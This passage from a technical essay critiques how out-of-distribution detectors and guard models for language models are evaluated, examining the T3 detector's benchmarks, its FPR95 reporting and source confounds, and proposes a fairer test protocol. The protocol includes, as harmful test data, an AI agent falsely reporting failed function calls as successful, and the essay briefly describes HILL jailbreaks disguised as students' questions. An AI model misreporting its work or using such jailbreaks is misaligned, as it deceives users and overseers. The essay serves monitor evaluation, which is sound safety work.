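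## Checking whether a good score reflects detection of unfamiliar inputs

An AUROC measures how well a detector separates two sets of inputs. If the sets also differ in image size, writing style or source, the detector may be picking up that difference rather than unfamiliarity. The CIFAR-100 detectors, for example, picked up traces of resizing. Image-recognition researchers have documented several such flaws in their test sets and repaired some of them. Tests of language-model monitors can have the same flaws.

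### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar images

A benchmark may use a collection of outdoor scenes as outliers, and some of those photographs may contain a dog. If "dog" is one of the classifier's classes, a detector is right to accept these photographs, but the benchmark counts each acceptance as an error. Suppose 10% of the images labeled as outliers contain an object from a known class, and two detectors both accept 95% of ordinary in-distribution images.

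| Detector | Real outliers accepted | Hidden ID images accepted | Measured FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 95% | 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14.0% |
| B | 8% | 40% | 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 40% = 11.2% |

Detector A is better on both kinds of image, but B gets the better result.

*In or Out?* (2023) introduced NINCO, an out-of-distribution test set for ImageNet-1K whose images contain no objects from the ImageNet-1K classes. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), its makers inspected every image by hand. Many detectors worked better than people had thought, because some of their recorded misses on earlier test sets were correct decisions about images that did contain such objects. However, most methods didn't work reliably with every classifier, and many combinations of method and classifier failed even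 "unit tests" made of deliberately easy outliers.

### New style mistaken for new content

Images of unfamiliar objects often come from a different collection than the reference data, with different cameras, framing or compression. A detector can then score well by responding to these differences instead of the objects. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes a test set designed to prevent this. It contains 31,807 images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K, in 637 classes chosen by hand to avoid ambiguous cases. On these images, many modern detectors were more sensitive to covariate shift (changes in style) than to semantic shift (new kinds of object), and many of the published improvements over older methods disappeared.

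*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) instead uses full-spectrum detection, which adds known classes in a new style to the test. The detector should accept these while still rejecting new classes, so a detector that reacts to style scores lower. A developer can do the same for a guard model by adding harmless conversations in a new format to the ID side of the test.

### Test classes in the pretraining data

Correcting for style creates a new problem, because an image outside the classifier's classes can still resemble the encoder's training data. Training on ImageNet-21K probably inflated some models' AUROC in Li and colleagues' comparison.

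The problem is worse for text. Feng and colleagues restricted the guard model's safety training set to exclude the test failures, but the base model may still have seen them in pretraining. One remedy is to write test conversations after the base model's training data were collected. If a detector does much better on old examples of a failure than on new examples of equal difficulty, exposure to the old examples during pretraining is a likely reason.

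### Settings chosen with the outliers in view

Most detectors have settings, such as the number of neighbours or the layer from which to take features. If a researcher tries several settings and reports the best result on the test outliers, they have tuned the detector on the same outliers used to evaluate it. Li and colleagues did this openly when they chose feature dimensions for Mahalanobis distance, to measure how much the score could improve.

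Some of the apparent gain can be luck. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and their measured AUROCs vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.025, which is realistic for a test with about 100 outliers. The highest-scoring one will look, on average, about 0.04 better than it is. Scores measured on the same test inputs are usually correlated, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Choosing settings on one kind of outlier and reporting results on others corrects for it.

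The choice of test images can also favour one type of score. *Revisiting Logit Distributions* describes ImageNet-O as a set of outliers that models consistently mistake for known classes with high confidence. Scores based on confidence are bound to do badly on it, so beating them there may be little evidence that another type of score is better on other outliers.

### Whether improvements carry over to other datasets

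Researchers who propose new detectors usually train their own classifiers and choose their own test sets. That is partly why VOS beat the energy score in two papers and did worse in a third. OpenOOD v1.5 tests nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K using one platform, which makes the results easier to compare.

Ganguly and colleagues looked for the strongest rivals to Forte on the OpenOOD v1.5 leaderboard. The best entries used an ordinary vision transformer with one of two fairly old scores, the classifier's largest raw output or relative Mahalanobis distance. DINOv2 did poorly with a linear classifier and the largest raw output, but it came first with nearest neighbours in one of the comparisons of frozen encoders described earlier. This agrees with the finding in *In or Out?* that a score can't be judged apart from the network that supplies its features. A developer who changes the encoder should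 repeat the test instead of assuming the published gain will carry over.

### Trust The Typical

T3 (Trust The Typical) is the text version of Forte that Ganguly and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. It is a good case for these checks because its claims are large and its appendix gives many of the details needed to examine them.

T3 runs each text through three encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2, and scales the vectors to length 1. It then computes Forte's four neighbourhood statistics for each encoder, giving 12 numbers per text. Ganguly and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM to the numbers from about 40,000 safe texts. A new text gets a high OOD score if its numbers are improbable.

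They argue that this design is better because attackers need to find only one new type of prompt, while the makers of guard models have to keep extending a list of known harms, which a model of safe use doesn't need. They claim the best results to date across 18 benchmarks, up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models, and consistent results across more than 14 languages and several specialised domains without retraining.

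Ganguly and colleagues describe their safe data inconsistently. In the main text, they name three collections, Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, and state that the data contain nothing harmful. In the appendix, they add a fourth, hh-rlhf, whose preferred answers they describe in their discussion as containing "extensive toxic content". Either they filtered that collection or they counted some harmful text as safe.

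### What the published FPR95 measures

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts that a detector flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. Their figures fit the opposite convention better. This is an inference from arithmetic, but three results support it:

- OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse, along with toxic ones. The test used 1,500 of the first kind and 600 of the second. An FPR95 of 22.17% is 133 out of 600, but no whole number out of 1,500 gives that percentage.
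- The lowest F1 in the OR-Bench results is 0.8333. A system that calls everything safe gets exactly this if "safe" is the positive class, because 2 × 1,500/(2 × 1,500 + 600) = 0.8333. If "harmful" were positive, calling everything harmful would give 0.44.
- A test on jailbreaks made by a method called HILL used 46 jailbreaks and 250 safe prompts. The FPR95 of 4.35% is 2 out of 46, and no whole number out of 250 matches it.

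On this reading, FPR95 is the share of harmful texts that get through when the detector flags 5% of safe ones. T3's 2.0% on OffensEval would mean that it missed 2.0% of the offensive posts at a 5% false alarm rate, whereas the paper's definition implies that it flagged 2.0% of safe prompts. Its 87.6% on BeaverTails would mean that the same version caught only about one in eight harmful texts. The Forte paper defines FPR95 as the T3 paper does, so its figures may need the same check.

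The arithmetic also affects the comparison on OR-Bench, where Llama Guard 3 has an FPR95 of 14.8% and the two versions of T3 have 22.2% and 25.2%. Ganguly and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard 3 is overfitted to this dataset. But Llama Guard 3 gives only two verdicts, and its AUROC and F1 imply that it flagged about 7.1% of the safe prompts while missing 14.8% of the toxic ones. T3's figures are for a 5% false alarm rate, so Llama Guard 3's lead may be smaller than it appears in the table, or there may be no lead.

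### The choice of rival

Ganguly and colleagues compare T3's 2.0% on OffensEval with 75.2% for "the best baseline", the guard model DuoGuard. Three other systems in their table do better than DuoGuard: Llama Guard 3 when scored by the probability behind its verdicts (70.0%), the guard model PolyGuard (53.2%), and the commercial toxicity filter Perspective API (51.7%). The next table gives FPR95 in percent for the six toxicity tests, and its last column divides the strongest rival's figure by T3's.

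| Test set | T3 with SVM | DuoGuard | Strongest rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 17.2 | 67.4 | 14.1 (Perspective) | 0.8 |
| Davidson | 3.5 | 61.7 | 10.7 (Perspective) | 3.0 |
| HASOC | 18.6 | 82.3 | 40.6 (Perspective) | 2.2 |
| HatEval | 4.1 | 81.2 | 25.9 (PolyGuard) | 6.4 |
| OffensEval | 2.0 | 75.2 | 51.7 (Perspective) | 25.7 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16.7 | 91.1 | 51.1 (Perspective) | 3.1 |

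T3 still does better on five of the six sets, usually by a factor of two to six. That is good for a system trained on no harmful examples, but far below a typical factor of 10 to 40.

How the competing methods were run also affects the comparison. PolyGuard takes a prompt and an answer as input, so Ganguly and colleagues gave it the same stock refusal as the answer to every prompt. They also adapted several image detectors to text. One of these, AdaScale, got an AUROC of 0.106 on the Davidson tweets, so reversing its score would have given 0.894. A result that far below chance suggests that the adaptation failed, so beating AdaScale is weak evidence for T3.

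### Harm, or source and format?

T3's results vary widely between tests, and so do the safe texts. In this table, "general mix" means the safe collections named above.

| Test | Safe texts | Texts to detect | AUROC, mixture | AUROC, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-policy violations | General mix | Prompts that break rules about code | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| OffensEval | General mix | Social-media posts | 0.989 | 0.994 |
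| AdvBench | General mix | Blunt harmful instructions | 0.968 | 0.958 |
| OR-Bench | OR-Bench's own safe prompts | OR-Bench's toxic prompts | 0.911 | 0.934 |
| WildGuardMix, test split | General mix | Harmful or adversarial prompts | 0.862 | 0.888 |
| BeaverTails | General mix | Harmful questions | 0.728 | 0.608 |
| XSTest | General mix | Short questions in everyday wording | 0.679 | 0.580 |
| hh-rlhf | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

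OffensEval consists of tweets, while the safe texts are mostly instructions to an assistant. A detector could separate the two without recognising offence. For example, suppose that the OOD scores of ordinary instructions follow N(0,1), that being a tweet adds 3 to the score, and that being offensive adds only another 0.5.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC, offensive tweets against instructions | 0.993 |
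| Offensive tweets missed when 5% of instructions are flagged | 3% |
| AUROC, offensive tweets against harmless tweets | 0.64 |
| Harmless tweets flagged at the same threshold | 91% |

The first two figures are close to T3's on OffensEval, although the detector in this example is nearly useless for moderating tweets. The numbers are invented, so they show only that the published test can't rule out the same problem in T3. OffensEval also contains inoffensive tweets, which would make a decisive control and take little extra work to test.

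Two results suggest that the source of the texts affects the score. In an introductory figure, Ganguly and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.944 for plain Mahalanobis distance, with Alpaca alone as the safe data and a mixture of toxic benchmarks as outliers. In the appendix, Mahalanobis distance reaches only 0.623 to 0.726 on the six toxicity sets. The main difference appears to be that the safe texts there come from several collections. If so, the first score was high largely because Alpaca is so uniform.

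The WildGuardMix test has a more direct flaw. It treats any harmful or adversarial prompt as a threat, including harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. T3 gets credit for flagging these harmless prompts, while guard models lose points for correctly letting them through. This may be why CIDER, an adapted nearest-neighbour detector, had an AUROC of 0.791 on the test split, higher than every guard model in the table. The safe half of the test comes from the general mix, although WildGuardMix has harmless prompts of its own.

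There is also good evidence that T3 detects more than differences in source. It reached 0.911 to 0.934 on OR-Bench, where source can't explain much of the result because the safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark. On OffensEval, a nearest-neighbour score on similar features reached only 0.803, but it should have done well if the format of tweets were enough. Ganguly and colleagues also tested T3 on the HILL jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests as students' questions, and it had an AUROC of 0.98. The encoders had probably not seen these prompts, since HILL dates from 2025, whereas the six toxicity sets date from 2017 to 2020.

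None of these points is conclusive. Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts, so the result doesn't show how often a detector fitted to ordinary prompts would interrupt such users, which is what an operator worried about needless refusals would want to know. DuoGuard had almost the same AUROC, 0.931, without being fitted to OR-Bench for this test. The HILL test used safe prompts from Dolly instead of harmless questions that begin "I am studying chemistry". Two misses in 46 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.5% to 15%.

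Most likely, T3 detects something related to harm, and differences in source and format raise many of its near-perfect results. On XSTest, where the wording is ordinary, it caught only 12% to 19% of the prompts at a 5% false alarm rate, if the reading of FPR95 above is right. Ganguly and colleagues accept that T3 fails where safe and harmful texts overlap. They cite hh-rlhf, on which every method they tried did about as well as chance, and recommend pairing T3 with a model that reasons about intent. They add, fairly, that guard models also depend on their training data. The hh-rlhf test is harsh, though, because a rejected answer may differ from the preferred one by a single word and may not be harmful.

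### Neighbours from the same benchmark

Two of T3's four statistics, recall and coverage, depend on the other texts in the batch. When Ganguly and colleagues used only the other two, precision and density, FPR95 rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. Most of T3's advantage therefore comes from comparing test inputs with each other.

This could explain how T3 detects tweets that a nearest-neighbour score misses. Thousands of tweets from one benchmark lie close together, so the ball around each tweet is small and contains no safe reference texts, which makes the tweet's recall and coverage zero. A large batch of harmless tweets would presumably look just as unusual, while a single offensive tweet among ordinary instructions would have a larger ball and look more normal. This is an inference, because the paper's description doesn't specify exactly how the batches were made up.

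In a live system, the batch would be small and mostly harmless. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a program for running language models, where it checks up to 32 unfinished answers at a time. This added only 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. These figures measure speed, so the developer would still need to measure recall with one harmful answer among 31 ordinary ones.

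The results also depend heavily on the encoder. When T3 used embedding models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, its FPR95 on OffensEval was between 28% and 41%, compared with 2.0% to 2.5% in the main test. Ganguly and colleagues note that T3 still beats the other OOD detectors when all of them use the larger models. But they also say on their conference poster that developers can plug better embedding models into T3 over time, and these figures suggest that an upgrade could make it much worse. One possible reason is that T3 used a single large encoder in these comparisons instead of three small ones.

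### Harmful text in 14 languages

For the multilingual test, Ganguly and colleagues used harmful prompts from two benchmarks, RTP-LX (14 languages) and XSafety (nine languages). Their safe prompts were 30,000 prompts from OpenAssistant, a multilingual collection. The researchers describe the detector as trained only on English but don't say whether they filtered the OpenAssistant prompts by language, and they name no separate set of harmless prompts in the other languages.

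If the safe prompts were all in English, a detector could pass the test by flagging everything in another language. If some were in other languages, T3 wasn't trained only on English. Either way, the test doesn't give a false alarm rate for each language, and the Swahili results show how high that rate can be.

In T3's defense, its mixture version did as well in English on RTP-LX (AUROC 0.955) as in the other 13 languages (0.952 to 0.961), so it didn't need a foreign language to reach that level. Multilingual encoders are also meant to place translations near each other. If they do, a harmless German question would be near its English equivalent, and T3 would accept it.

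Results from one variant of T3 suggest that a prompt's language may contribute to its score. Ganguly and colleagues had a language model write a short safety analysis of each prompt and put it in front of the prompt before encoding. AUROC fell to 0.907 in English but rose to between 0.970 and 0.987 in the other languages. They found that the language model often wrote its labels in the language of the prompt, which made the features less consistent. The extra non-English text made non-English prompts easier to separate from the safe ones, which is consistent with an effect of language. The analysis may have affected detection in other ways, so a test on harmless German prompts would be better evidence.

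### A protocol for a fair test

A test that separates unfamiliarity from harm needs four groups of conversations. For the to-do-list assistant, they could look like this.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Successful function calls, honestly reported | Known types of abuse |
| Unfamiliar | Failed function calls, honestly reported | Failed function calls, reported as successful |

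The test could then proceed as follows:

1. **Match the sources.** Take the harmless and harmful conversations in each row from the same source, with the same format, languages and range of lengths. Then train a simple classifier on length, punctuation and formatting alone. If it can tell harmless from harmful, the match isn't good enough.
2. **Include harmless novelty.** For every new language, format or topic among the harmful conversations, add harmless ones of the same kind, and report the share flagged for each kind separately.
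3. **Hold out whole types of failure.** Keep them out of the reference data, the guard model's training data and any prompts used to generate outliers. Use one type to choose settings and report results on the others. Include some examples written after the base model's training data were collected.
4. **Fix the false positive rate.** Set the threshold on separate familiar, harmless conversations, for example at 1%, and use the same rate for every rival. Score conversations one at a time, or in batches with a realistic share of failures.

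The most informative result is the difference in flag rates between the two unfamiliar groups. In the tweet example, the detector flagged 97% of the offensive tweets and 91% of the harmless ones, so its flags barely helped distinguish the two. It might still be useful for sending tweets to a slower monitor, if that monitor can handle nearly all of them.

Each group has to be large enough to estimate the rate in question. If a detector flags 2 of 200 harmless conversations in a new format, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 3.6%. If it flags 20 of 2,000, the range narrows to about 0.6% to 1.5%.
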